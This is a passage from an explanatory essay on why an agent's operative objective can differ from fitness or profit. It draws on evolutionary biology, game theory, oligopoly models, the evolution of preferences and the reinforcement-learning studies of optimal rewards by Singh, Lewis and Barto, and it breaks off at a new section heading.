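Human genetics supports this picture. *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation* (Koch and Sunyaev, 2021) reviews studies that search the whole genome and reports that versions of genes with large effects on traits such as height tend to be rarer than those with small effects. This would not happen if selection affected none of them. Koch and Sunyaev describe an emerging view that most variation comes from a huge supply of weak-effect mutations, which selection removes inefficiently. But it is often unclear whether selection acts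 on the measured trait or on something else that the same genes affect.

Selection should also leave more variation where mistakes do less harm. In computer simulations of evolving fish, Giske (2013) found little variation in how frightened fish responded to light and to other fish, but more in how hungry fish responded to food and competitors. This is consistent with mistakes near a predator doing more harm, although other features of the simulation might also explain it.

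### When variation is itself adaptive

Dall and colleagues argue that much variation in behaviour may be useful rather than a collection of errors. Selection can preserve several types if each does better when it is rare, as in some contests, or if different behaviours succeed at different times and places. But they also list mutation and migration, which constantly introduce new variants, among the causes of variation, so their account includes the explanation above.

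Variation can benefit a lineage through bet-hedging, which reduces the risk that one bad season will destroy it. Suppose an insect's eggs can hatch early or late, and mild and frosty springs are equally common. Insects that hatch early quadruple in number in a mild spring but all die in a frosty one. Late hatching leaves numbers unchanged in both.

- A lineage that always hatches early dies out in the first frosty spring.
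- A lineage that always hatches late never grows.
- A lineage in which a third of the eggs hatch early doubles in a mild spring and shrinks to two thirds in a frosty one, so it grows by a third over the two.

No other proportion does better in the long run, yet every spring some insects would have done better to hatch at the other time. The benefit of mixing hatching times depends on frost striking the whole population at once. If frost struck each nest independently, early hatching would double the population every year and be the best choice for all.

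Bet-hedging does not explain inherited differences well. It requires each lineage to produce both early and late hatchers, because a gene that made all its carriers hatch early would disappear in the first frost. Chance then determines whether a particular egg hatches early, and early hatchers do not have more early-hatching young than late hatchers do. Bet-hedging could therefore account for some developmental noise, but not for the roughly half of lasting differences that Dochtermann, Schwab and Sih attribute to additive genetic effects.

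In the simple model of Weinreich and colleagues, random noise in behaviour with a standard deviation of σ also reduces average fitness by the same amount, about σ²/2*V* in the units used here, wherever the animal's expected behaviour lies. If the expected behaviour is already optimal, every deviation is harmful, so selection always favours less noise. If the optimum has moved, some deviations are improvements, and a gene that increases noise may spread with them. This is more likely when offspring inherit the improvement, because otherwise one unlucky generation can eliminate the gene while it is still rare.

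A population can therefore be optimal although no individual is, but only under certain conditions. A mixture can outperform every uniform population when the whole population faces the same unpredictable seasons, or when the value of a behaviour depends on who else shows it. For example, Dall and colleagues cite a study in which great tit pairs with one bold and one shy partner seemed to raise more young than pairs of two bold or two shy birds. An optimal average is not enough. If half the birds in a population lay one unit too early and half lay one unit too late, the average date is optimal, but each bird still loses 1/42 of its fitness, or about 2.4%.

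It is hard to tell which explanation applies to a particular trait. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* (2015) found ample genetic variation in learning ability in natural populations of fruit flies, most of it additive, and concluded that this excludes balancing selection, which preserves different versions of a gene. The result counts against an advantage for flies with two different versions, like that of sickle-cell carriers, but it is weaker evidence against an advantage for rare types, which can preserve additive variation. A direct test would vary the proportions of good and poor learners in several populations and measure whether each type leaves more young when it is rare.

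## Competition and standards that depend on what others do

An advantage for rare types is one case in which the payoff of a behaviour depends on what others do. McNamara and colleagues consider such cases ubiquitous in nature. The best size for an animal may depend on the size of its competitors, and the value of producing sons depends on how many sons other mothers produce. Whether a parent gains by deserting its brood to find another mate depends on whether its partner stays and how many mates are available. A biologist cannot score an action in any of these cases without first describing the population.

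### The Hawk-Dove game

John Maynard Smith and other biologists developed the Hawk-Dove game in the 1970s to study fights between animals of the same species. Suppose two animals compete for a prize worth 2 units of fitness. An animal that plays Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which lowers its fitness by 4 units. An animal that plays Dove makes threats but retreats if the other attacks.

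Two Hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so they average −1. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the prize and gets 2, while the Dove gets 0. Two Doves each have an even chance of the prize, so they average 1. If a fraction *p* of opponents play Hawk, the average payoff from playing Hawk is

−*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p*,

and the average payoff from playing Dove is 1 − *p*.

| Opponents that play Hawk | Payoff from Hawk | Payoff from Dove |
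|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| All | −1 | 0 |

An animal whose operative objective is to win as many contests as possible does very well among Doves and very badly among Hawks, so playing Hawk has no fixed score that its objective could match. McNamara and colleagues write fitness as *W*(π′, π), where π′ is one animal's strategy and π is the strategy of the rest of the population. The function stays the same, but the animal controls only π′, and π changes as the population evolves.

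With these payoffs, the population settles where animals play Hawk half the time. Maynard Smith and George Price called such an end point an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if every rare mutant either does worse than the residents, or does equally well at first and then worse once it becomes slightly more common. When half of all opponents play Hawk, a mutant that always plays Hawk earns 0.5, like everyone else. But if such mutants raise the share of Hawk play to 60%, Hawk earns 0.2 and Dove earns 0.4, so the mutants decline. The calculation is the same whether every animal plays Hawk half the time or half the animals always play Hawk.

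The average payoff at this point is 0.5, although animals in a population of Doves would average 1. Injuries account for the difference, because a quarter of the contests are between two Hawks. No animal can recover the loss by changing its own behaviour, and a population of Doves would not last, since a single Hawk in it would get 2. More dangerous weapons would raise the average payoff. If an injury reduced an animal's payoff by 8 instead of 4, the population would settle at one quarter Hawk and the average would be 0.75.

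### Arms races and the cuckoo's host

Competition can also push a trait in one direction for a long time. A tall trunk helps a forest tree mainly by lifting its leaves above those of its neighbours. If every tree were half as tall, each would get about as much light as before and could use the resources saved on wood to make seeds. But if only one tree stopped growing early, its neighbours would shade it.

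In 1979, Dawkins and John Krebs described similar arms races between species, in which an improvement on one side creates selection for an improvement on the other. They noted that the two sides often have unequal stakes. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal, but a rabbit that loses one dies, so selection for speed should be stronger on the rabbit.

Common cuckoos and the birds that raise their young are a well-studied case. A cuckoo lays an egg in the nest of another bird, such as a reed warbler, and the cuckoo chick usually pushes the warbler's own eggs or young out. A warbler can guard against this by ejecting eggs that look odd, but it sometimes ejects one of its own by mistake.

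Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warbler that ejects odd eggs saves an average of 2 young if a cuckoo has visited the nest and loses an average of 0.1 if none has. Ejecting odd eggs then increases the warbler's average number of young if cuckoos visit more than about 5% of nests. If cuckoos evolve eggs that look more like a warbler's, ejecting might save only 0.5 young and lose 0.3, and it would help only if cuckoos visited more than 37.5% of nests. The right rule for the warbler therefore depends on how common cuckoos are and how closely their eggs resemble its own.

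Michael Brooke, Nicholas Davies and David Noble saw a change of this kind at Wicken Fen in England. Cuckoos used far fewer reed warbler nests there in 1997 than in the mid-1980s. Over the same period, the warblers went from rejecting about three quarters of badly matching model eggs to rejecting about one quarter. The researchers thought this decline was too fast to be purely genetic, so individual warblers were probably adjusting to the number of cuckoos.

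Warblers that accept the cuckoo's egg go on to feed the chick until it is several times their own weight. Davies, Rebecca Kilner and Noble showed in 1998 that they do this partly because a single cuckoo chick calls so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers. When the researchers put a blackbird or thrush chick of similar size in a nest, the warblers brought it less food than a cuckoo, but they fed the other chick as much as a cuckoo when a loudspeaker beside the nest played cuckoo calls.

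In biology, manipulation means getting another animal to act against that animal's own fitness, as a cuckoo chick does when a warbler feeds it. The warbler's operative objective is roughly to satisfy the begging it sees and hears, while the external criterion is the survival of its own young. Selection favours cuckoos that exploit the warbler's objective more effectively, so the mismatch can grow. Mayflies make a similar error when they lay eggs on asphalt, but roads do not evolve to attract more mayflies.

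Warblers may fail to evolve a complete defence because the stakes are again unequal. All of a cuckoo's ancestors fooled a host, whereas many of a warbler's ancestors never met a cuckoo. A better rule may also be hard to find. Arnon Lotem pointed out in 1993 that if hosts learned to recognise their chicks from their first brood, a bird that raised a cuckoo first would reject all its own young afterwards.

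### How another objective can earn more

In the cases above, the standard changes while the agent's objective stays the same. But even an agent that pursues the right quantity can end up with less of it than one that pursues something else, because others respond to what they expect the agent to do.

Suppose that firms A and B sell the same product, have no costs and choose their output at the same time. If they make *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, the price is 12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ dollars. Firm A's profit is

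*q*₁(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂),

which is highest when *q*₁ = (12 − *q*₂)/2. The same applies to B with the outputs swapped. Both conditions hold only when each firm makes 4 units, so the price is $4 and each firm earns $16.

Now suppose that A values each unit it sells at $3 more than the price, and B knows this. A maximises *q*₁(15 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), so it chooses *q*₁ = (15 − *q*₂)/2. B expects A to produce more and cuts its own output to avoid driving the price down further. A makes 6 units, B makes 3, and A earns $18 in real profit, which does not include the extra $3 a unit.

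| | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 4 | 4 | $4 | $16 | $16 |
| A values units by an extra $3 and B knows | 6 | 3 | $3 | $18 | $9 |
| A values units by an extra $3 and B does not know | 5.5 | 4 | $2.50 | $13.75 | $10 |

In the last row, B still makes 4 units because it thinks A is maximising profit. A's unusual objective now costs it $2.25 compared with maximising profit.

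*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) separates two effects of such a bias. The direct effect comes from the agent's own departure from its best action, and the indirect effect comes from how others respond. A small bias has a tiny direct effect because profit hardly changes near its maximum. If A values each unit at an extra 30 cents, it loses about 2 cents of profit when B does not react but gains about 38 cents when B does.

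Firm A would earn even more if B believed in the extra $3 and A secretly ignored it. If B makes 3 units, A's most profitable output is 4.5, which would earn it $20.25. So B has good reason to doubt anything A merely announces. To benefit from another objective, A needs a commitment that B can see and A cannot easily reverse.

### Managers with another objective

An owner can make such a commitment by giving control to someone who wants something other than profit. John Vickers explored this idea in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985). He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that extortionists use thugs because a thug's threats are believable even when carrying them out would bring no profit.

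Vickers applied this to a firm that has a market to itself and faces a possible newcomer. After entry, the established firm earns more by sharing the market than by starting a price war, so a newcomer that expects it to maximise profit will enter. If its manager cares mostly about market share, the newcomer has reason to expect a price war and stay out. The owner then earns more than from either sharing the market or fighting a price war.

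Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, asked what contracts owners would choose if they all understood this. In their model, each owner first promises a manager pay that depends on

α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue.

The managers then learn each other's contracts and choose their outputs. A manager on such a contract treats a unit that costs *c* to make as though it cost α*c*. With no costs, revenue equals profit and the contract has no effect, so suppose instead that each unit costs $3 to make and the price is 15 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. The profits for any given outputs are the same as before. A manager paid only on revenue ignores the $3 cost and behaves exactly as firm A does when it values each unit at an extra $3.

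When each owner chooses the best contract given the other's, both set α at 0.2, which has the same effect as adding $2.40 to the value of each unit. Each entry in the table gives A's profit, then B's.

| | B's manager maximises profit | B's manager adds $2.40 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| A's manager maximises profit | $16, $16 | $10.24, $17.92 |
| A's manager adds $2.40 a unit | $17.92, $10.24 | $11.52, $11.52 |

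Each owner earns more by distorting their manager's objective, whatever the other owner does, but when both do it, both earn less than if neither had. Customers benefit because each firm makes 4.8 units instead of 4, which lowers the price.

The result requires managers to know each other's contracts, an assumption Fershtman and Judd defend by arguing that contracts last long enough for managers to learn about them. It also requires demand or costs to be uncertain when the owners write the contracts, because uncertainty makes owners want managers who can respond to events. Without it, an owner could order a manager to make 4 units, and the rival firm's owner would gain nothing by trying to influence a manager who cannot react.

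The direction of the distortion depends on how the firms compete. If they set prices instead of quantities and their products differ, an owner wants a manager who charges more than the profit-maximising price, because the rival will then raise its price too. Suppose that each firm has no costs and sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units when it charges *p* and its rival charges *r*. If both maximise profit, each charges $4 and earns $32. If each owner penalises its manager for every unit sold and chooses the most profitable penalty, each firm charges about $4.36 and earns about $33.30, while customers are worse off.

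Fershtman and Judd also show that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. In the quantity example, the extra value that owners choose is $2.40 a unit with two firms, about $1.07 with ten and about $0.12 with a hundred. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so in this model its owner wants a manager who maximises profit.

### The evolution of preferences

Owners choose a manager's objective deliberately, but selection could produce the same effect without anyone choosing. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, in which individuals inherit preferences and choose the actions that best satisfy those preferences. The actions produce material payoffs, such as food, money or offspring, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs spread. Heifetz and colleagues cite Güth and Yaari's work as one of several models in which a concern for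 fairness can survive.

Suppose one person, the proposer, offers a way to split $10, and another, the responder, can accept it or refuse and leave both with nothing. A responder who wants only money will accept $1, so a proposer who knows this will offer $1. A responder who is known to refuse anything below $4 will get $4. If proposers cannot tell the two kinds of responder apart, they will make both the same offer, and the one who refuses low offers will sometimes get nothing.

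*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) proved a much more general result. In almost every game of the kind it studies, and for almost every type of bias, some amount of the bias increases an individual's material payoff when the others have none. Selection that favours higher payoffs therefore cannot lead to a population in which everyone simply maximises payoff. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, similar to the sense in which almost every point in a square lies off its diagonal.

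The theorem requires that players see each other's preferences and can adjust their actions by small amounts, and that payoffs change smoothly. If an agent has only a few options and clearly prefers one, a slight bias may not change its choice. The theorem also does not determine how large the surviving biases are or in which direction they go. In a game where a little altruism helps, a little spite will usually hurt, and the reverse may be true in another game. In the paper's example, which resembles the two firms above, the population ends up overestimating the return on its own actions. A firm that wrongly believed the price to be $3 higher would behave just like one that placed an extra $3 of value on each unit.

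Which populations can be stable depends heavily on whether individuals see each other's preferences. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analysed games with a limited number of options, allowing players to have any preferences. They found that when preferences are visible, a population can be stable only if it earns the highest average payoff available when everyone behaves alike. When preferences are hidden, it can be stable only if no one could get a higher material payoff by acting differently while everyone else carried on as before.

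In the Hawk-Dove game, these conditions select different outcomes. With hidden preferences, the population plays Hawk half the time and earns 0.5 on average. With visible preferences, that population is not stable, because mutants could treat residents as residents treat each other, but recognise other mutants and play Dove with them. They would earn 0.5 against residents and 1 against each other, so they would spread. Only a population in which everyone plays Dove meets the condition for visible preferences, although meeting it does not guarantee stability.

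Players may also see each other's preferences only some of the time. Heifetz and colleagues worked out what happens in their example when players see them in a given share of encounters. They assume that the two products differ slightly, but putting the numbers for firms A and B into their formula still gives a good idea of the pattern.

| Share of encounters in which preferences are visible | Extra value per unit that evolves |
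|---|---|
| All | $2.40 |
| Half | $1.26 |
| One in ten | $0.26 |
| None | $0 |

Whether an equilibrium is stable depends on how much players learn about each other's preferences, as well as how often they learn it. Dekel and colleagues found that even a small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences perfectly can destabilise even a strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing strategy alone. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that all strict equilibria remain stable if the signals about preferences are almost uninformative, however frequent they are.

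A central question is therefore whether real preferences are visible enough to others. In *From fitness to utility*, Sterelny describes an argument by the economists Robert Frank and Herbert Gintis that human emotions make these preferences visible. People who seem trustworthy get better partners, and the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. On this account, moral emotions evolved both to motivate good behaviour and to advertise it. Frank gives the example of blushing after a lie. Someone who could suppress such automatic reactions might lie more successfully, but could also react more slowly to real danger.

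When faking is possible but costly, Heifetz and colleagues find that the population evolves to exaggerate its bias. With the numbers for A and B, and a cost equal to the square of the difference between the real and displayed values, firms would display an extra value of about $2.45 a unit when their real one is about $1.96. A real bias therefore remains, but it is smaller than it would be if faking were impossible.

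Gintis and others also rely on experiments in which people cooperate, or pay to punish cheats, when they cannot gain a reputation by doing so. According to Sterelny, economists who defend the self-interested model reply that such experiments are designed to defeat habits that serve people's interests in daily life, where they usually have a reputation to protect. The experiments are good evidence that people's motives include more than money, but weaker evidence that those motives reduce people's material payoffs outside the laboratory.

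*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises the different objection that these models limit the strategies individuals can use. Without those limits, mutants that imitate the residents but cooperate with each other can invade any inefficient population, so preferences that lead to inefficient behaviour no longer survive. But such strategies may be harder to learn and carry out than maximising a utility. If this complexity reduces the mutants' fitness enough, the simpler preferences may survive after all.

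Another objective can evolve even when preferences are hidden, if individuals tend to meet others of their own type. Biologists and economists call this assortative matching, and it happens, for instance, when relatives live close together. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show that selection then favours a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality. If an individual chooses *x*, its opponent chooses *y*, and *F*(*x*, *y*) is the individual's material payoff, it maximises

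(1 − κ)*F*(*x*, *y*) + κ*F*(*x*, *x*).

As in Paternotte's analysis of relatives, the second term is what the individual would get if its opponent acted as it does. The weight κ depends on how assortative the matching is. If a rare mutant has a probability κ of meeting another of its type, the whole expression is its expected payoff, so an individual that maximises it does what selection favours. With random matching, κ is zero and selection favours individuals that maximise their own payoff.

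In the Hawk-Dove game with κ at one half, individuals would play Hawk only one time in six and earn an average payoff of about 0.94. The review *Evolutionarily stable preferences* links results of this kind to Hamilton's rule.

Partners can also choose each other. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), matches are stable only if no two individuals would both do better by pairing with each other. Neither selfish preferences nor preferences for efficient outcomes always prevail in this model. The preferences that evolve therefore depend on how individuals meet and what they know about each other, as well as on the payoffs.

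### Whether markets select firms that maximise profit

Economists often assume that firms maximise profit. Many defend the assumption with an evolutionary argument that goes back to Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953. As Heifetz and colleagues summarise it, more profitable rivals drive out firms that fail to act as if they were maximising profit. This can happen even if no firm tries to maximise profit or knows its own costs. Alchian's own claim was weaker. He thought a firm could survive by making any profit, not just the largest possible one, and could do so by luck.

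The argument is most convincing for markets with many small firms, where no firm can influence the others by having an unusual objective. Fershtman and Judd's result for large numbers of firms supports the argument in such markets. Heifetz and colleagues also cite Alvaro Sandroni, who showed in 2000 that a market can drive out traders who make less accurate predictions than others.

Even in such markets, selection works only if profitable firms keep the rules that made them profitable, and if those firms grow or others copy them. Sidney Winter raised problems of this kind in 1964. Selection also cannot favour a rule that no firm has tried. If every baker in a town charges too little for bread, the baker who undercharges least may make the most profit without coming close to the maximum possible.

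How firms fund their growth can also affect whether selection favours profit maximisers. In 2002, Lawrence Blume and David Easley analysed a model of a whole economy in which prices change as firms grow and shrink. When firms could grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, selection favoured profit maximisers, as Friedman claimed, although the economy did not always become efficient. When firms could also attract outside investment, selection did not always favour profit maximisers.

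In a market with only a few firms, the argument is much weaker. A firm can earn more profit by visibly committing to an objective other than profit, as firm A does. A hidden commitment can also help a firm survive if selection compares it only with its direct rivals. When B does not know about A's extra $3 a unit, A earns $13.75 and B earns $10. If the less profitable of the two has to close, B closes, even though B maximised profit and A would have earned $16 by doing the same. If both firms instead compete for investment with firms in many other markets where profits are $16, A's objective puts it at a disadvantage.

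Mark Schaffer showed in 1989 that selection on relative profit can keep two direct rivals at an output where neither makes any money. Suppose firms A and B each make 6 units, which drives the price to zero. If B cuts its output to 5, the price rises to $1, so B earns $5 and A earns $6. B's profit has risen, but B now earns less than A, so selection on relative profit favours A.

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found in 1999 that profit maximisation can also conflict with survival when a firm's earnings are uncertain. In their model, a firm that maximises the expected value of its payments to its owners, counting later payments for less, is certain to fail eventually because it pays out money it could have kept as a reserve against bad years. If such a firm has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 37% chance of surviving for a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for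 a thousand years. A firm that starts with the same risk but halves it every year by adding to its reserves has about a 98% chance of never failing. After a long enough time, almost all the surviving firms would be ones that had not maximised the value of their payments to owners.

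## Why the best operative objective can differ from fitness

Animals and machines have limited information, computing ability and time to learn. An agent with such limits can achieve more fitness by pursuing something other than fitness. Similarly, a walker lost in thick fog may reach a village sooner by always going downhill than by trying to head for a village they cannot see. Going downhill works because the walker lacks information. Vickers's owner, by contrast, gains from a manager with another objective because a rival reacts to it.

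### Preferences in place of fixed responses

An animal can manage without preferences if it has a fixed response to each situation, as *Stentor* may do with a set of thresholds. This works well when only a few situations matter and each has one best response. But an animal that can distinguish ten levels each of hunger, thirst, danger and distance to food faces 10,000 combinations, and a separate response for each would be hard to evolve. If it instead assigns a value to each available action and takes the one with the highest value, it needs only a few rules for how hunger or danger changes those values.

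Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that this is what preferences are for. By a preference he means an internal state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the expected value of an outcome or action. He thinks many animals, including some insects, plausibly have preferences. Selection should favour them when the environment varies in ways that matter to the animal and the animal has many possible actions with different benefits and drawbacks. A trip to a waterhole, for example, provides water but takes time and energy and may expose the animal to a predator.

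Sterelny argues that the parts of an animal's body share interests, so its internal signals of need tend to be reliable. If so, a simple drive such as thirst may often be enough. Spurrett thinks this is too optimistic. Calorie-free sweeteners trigger the same receptors as sugar, and the signal from a salt receptor depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body. Parasites inside an animal may also have interests opposed to its own. Even with perfect signals, the animal would have to weigh its needs against each other.

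Spurrett explains why preferences would be useful, but not to what extent any species has them. He accepts that no organism represents values completely and consistently, because doing so takes resources. An animal might have detailed preferences among foods and still switch between feeding and resting without comparing the two.

Fawcett, Marshall and Higginson (2015) point out in *The Evolution of Mechanisms Underlying Behaviour* that selection can change behaviour only by changing the mechanisms that produce it. Many of these mechanisms are simple. Moths, for example, escape from bats with a hearing system of no more than four sensory cells. Simple rules of thumb can have advantages over an exact solution. In a model by Higginson, Fawcett and Houston, a foraging rule that evolved when complexity was penalised was less accurate than the optimal strategy found by dynamic programming. But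 it produced sensible behaviour in conditions similar to those it had evolved in, which helps an animal in situations that none of its ancestors met.

A rule that departs from the simplest calculation can also save time. The animal in the earlier example of hunger and thirst alternates between eating and drinking once the two are equally urgent. If food and water were far apart, it would waste much of its time walking between them. Marshall and colleagues found that an animal does better if each drive suppresses the other, so that it sticks with one activity for a while before switching.

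### Why food and sex have a value of their own

An animal could in principle want only more descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want so much else. They credit one answer to the economist Arthur Robson (2001). People have to learn which foods are good where they live, and they have too few children to learn this from births alone. If a child has a 60% chance of surviving on one diet and a 50% chance on another, a statistician would need nearly 400 births on each diet to detect the difference reliably. Someone who enjoys certain nutrients can compare the two diets after a few meals.

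Samuelson and Swinkels add an answer based on what people cannot know in advance. In their model, an agent can accept or refuse an option, such as a meal. It succeeds, for instance by surviving to breed, with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it refuses. It receives a signal about each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. Success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, while accepting has a utility *y* of its own. The agent therefore accepts if

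*y* + (estimate of *p*) − (estimate of *q*) > 0.

If *y* is zero, the agent cares only about success and eats only when it believes eating will help. Selection favours whichever value of *y* makes success most likely.

The crucial assumption is that the agent uses one rule for both signals. An ideal agent would rely more on the better signal, but it would have to know how reliable each one is. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that mutations can easily make an animal like a food slightly more, but can hardly give it accurate knowledge of nutrition or the risk of famine.

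They prove that a *y* of zero is best if the agent interprets its signals correctly. If it does not, some other value is almost always better. The best *y* satisfies

E[*p* − *q* | estimated difference = −*y*] = 0,

where E is an average over all the situations in which the agent's estimate of *p* − *q* equals −*y*. In other words, the agent should be undecided exactly when eating and refusing are, on average, equally good.

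In one of the paper's examples, refusing always gives a one in three chance of success, but the agent's signal about this is a random number between 0 and 1. The chance of success if the agent does not refuse is *p*, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and which the agent sees exactly. With *y* at zero, the agent succeeds 50% of the time. It refuses too often because, when it is undecided, *p* averages one half, well above one third. The best *y* is one third, which raises the success rate to 52.5%. An agent that knew both probabilities would succeed 55.6% of the time.

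The utility of an action makes up for what the agent fails to understand, rather than measuring how much the action contributes to fitness. For example, people who enjoy sex and know that courtship leads to it do not need a separate taste for courtship.

The correction also depends on the agent's mistakes in close decisions rather than its average mistake. Suppose the true advantage of eating is 0.1 plus half of the agent's estimate. When the agent estimates the advantage at 0.4, the true figure is 0.3, so it overrates the meal. But when it estimates −0.1, the true figure is 0.05, and it refuses a meal it should eat. If most of its estimates are high, it overrates food on average but would still do better if it liked food more. The best *y* is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the true advantage were 0.1 plus only a tenth of the estimate, the best *y* would be 0.1/0.1 = 1, as large as the utility of success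 itself. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that nobody can choose to stop blinking for long because people rarely have good evidence that not blinking is wise.

The same reasoning can explain temptation. A person deciding whether to hunt may have good information about the dangers of the trip. A person with a steak in front of them may misjudge the risk of famine when deciding whether they can safely go without it. Suppose the best extra utility for eating is 0.1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. A single fixed taste for steak cannot provide both, but if eating steak adds 0.1 and leaving a visible steak uneaten lowers utility by 0.2, the extra utility is right in both cases. Such a person may sensibly keep food out of sight, even when they know they could resist it.

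On this account, the discomfort of resisting food was useful in the past and is not simply a result of modern abundance. The model shows that selection could produce such feelings, but the examples of blinking and steak only illustrate the theory. A test would have to check whether temptation is stronger where people's information has historically been worse.

### Why happiness is relative

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument that people use to rank their options. They assume that happiness has a minimum and a maximum, and that people cannot distinguish two options if the difference in expected happiness is too small, just as a bathroom scale cannot show which of two letters is heavier.

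Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 100 and the forager cannot notice a difference of less than 5 points. Over many years, a day's harvest can be anything from 0 to 1,000 grams. If happiness rises evenly over this range, each point represents 10 grams. Two patches that yield 400 and 440 grams then differ by only 4 points, and the forager cannot tell which is better. But if this season's harvests are all between 350 and 550 grams, the whole scale could cover just that range. Each point would then represent 2 grams, and the two patches would differ by 20 points.

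The scale has to move when conditions change. In a season with harvests between 700 and 900 grams, a forager who kept the old scale would reach its maximum every day and could not tell a good patch from a better one. Rayo and Becker find that selection favours a happiness function that measures success against a benchmark and updates the benchmark as new information arrives. When people can detect only fairly large differences, the best function is a single step, with high happiness above the benchmark and low happiness below it. People then prefer whatever gives them the best chance of beating the benchmark.

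Habits and comparisons with other people are two ways to set the benchmark. Yesterday's harvest and a neighbour's harvest both contain information about what is possible today. Similarly, an employer may pay a salesperson for doing better than colleagues in the same market, so that the pay depends less on the state of the economy.

The model also predicts that happiness keeps returning to its long-term average. Someone whose harvests double permanently will be happier only until the benchmark catches up. Their operative objective is to do well relative to what they expect, while the external criterion depends on how much they gather. This mismatch is useful only because of the limits on happiness. Someone who could feel arbitrarily small differences could rank patches equally well on a fixed scale.

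A person who expects the pleasure of success to fade may see less reason to work for it. Robson and Samuelson (2011) use a related model to explain why the utility that guides a choice might differ from the utility people experience afterwards. If people overestimate how happy success will make them, they still have a strong incentive to pursue it.

### The optimal reward problem

Researchers can test these ideas directly in a simulated world by giving a learner different objectives and measuring its fitness under each. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set this up for reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. They keep the learner the same and search for the reward that leads it to the highest fitness:

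*r*\* = arg maxᵣ E[*F*(*h*)], with *M* drawn from *P* and *h* from ⟨*A*(*r*), *M*⟩.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *A* is the learner, including its learning method, its memory and the length of its life.
- *r* is a reward function that the learner can use, and *r*\* is the best one.
- *P* gives the probability of each environment *M* that the learner might be born into.
- ⟨*A*(*r*), *M*⟩ is the process in which the learner, using the reward *r*, lives in the environment *M*.
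- *h* is the resulting history, a record of everything the learner observes and does in its life.
- *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history.
- E is an average over environments and histories, and "arg maxᵣ" means the *r* that makes this average as large as possible.

In the terms used here, *F* is the external criterion and *r* is what the learner tries to maximise. Fitness itself is one of the available choices of *r*, so the best reward does at least as well as fitness. The experiments test whether some other reward does better.

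In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, the learner lives on a 6-by-6 grid, which barriers divide into four connected rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. These corners vary between environments but stay the same throughout a life of 75,000 steps. Eating satisfies the learner's hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but the learner cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with 10% probability at each step.

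The learner uses a standard method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. If the action brings a reward *r* and leads to state *s*′, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards

*r* + 0.99 × (the highest *Q* available in *s*′).

Information about food therefore spreads backwards one step at a time, from eating to drinking. This is slow when food and water are far apart. In the worst case they are 16 steps apart, and the learner has about a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) of reaching the food before getting thirsty again, even if every step succeeds.

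Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gives a fixed number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The learner is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. That row penalises thirst by 0.04 a step, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Many reward functions beat the best one that depended only on hunger, and all of them penalised thirst. Singh and colleagues show the size of the advantage only in a graph, but report that the advantage was statistically significant (*p* < 0.00001). Learners with a much larger penalty were thirsty less often but spent too little time eating.

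A fixed reward can encourage drinking from birth because water is useful in every environment. Each agent still has to learn where the water is, since its location varies.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search through a list of reward functions with artificial evolution, in which the functions mutated and the most successful survived. Evolution found better rewards than the original search had. When Niekum added irrelevant variables to the information that rewards could depend on, evolution slowed only a little. This makes it more plausible that natural selection could find useful proxies, although the world in the experiment was very small.

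A second experiment by Singh and colleagues shows the effect of a limited lifespan. Food is inside two boxes, and the learner must open a box and eat at the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first half of the learner's life. The best reward still makes opening them slightly attractive, so the learner "plays" with the empty boxes and already knows how to reach and open them by the time food appears. A learner rewarded only for eating can start learning this only when the food arrives.

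Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, relate this result to animal behaviour. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward, and hungry rats sometimes explore a new place instead of eating. Psychologists once suspected that animals learn to enjoy exploring because it leads to food, but young children explore before they could have learned this. Singh and colleagues conclude that a taste for play and exploration is built in, like a taste for food, and differs mainly in being less directly connected with fitness.

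### Agents with poor models or short plans

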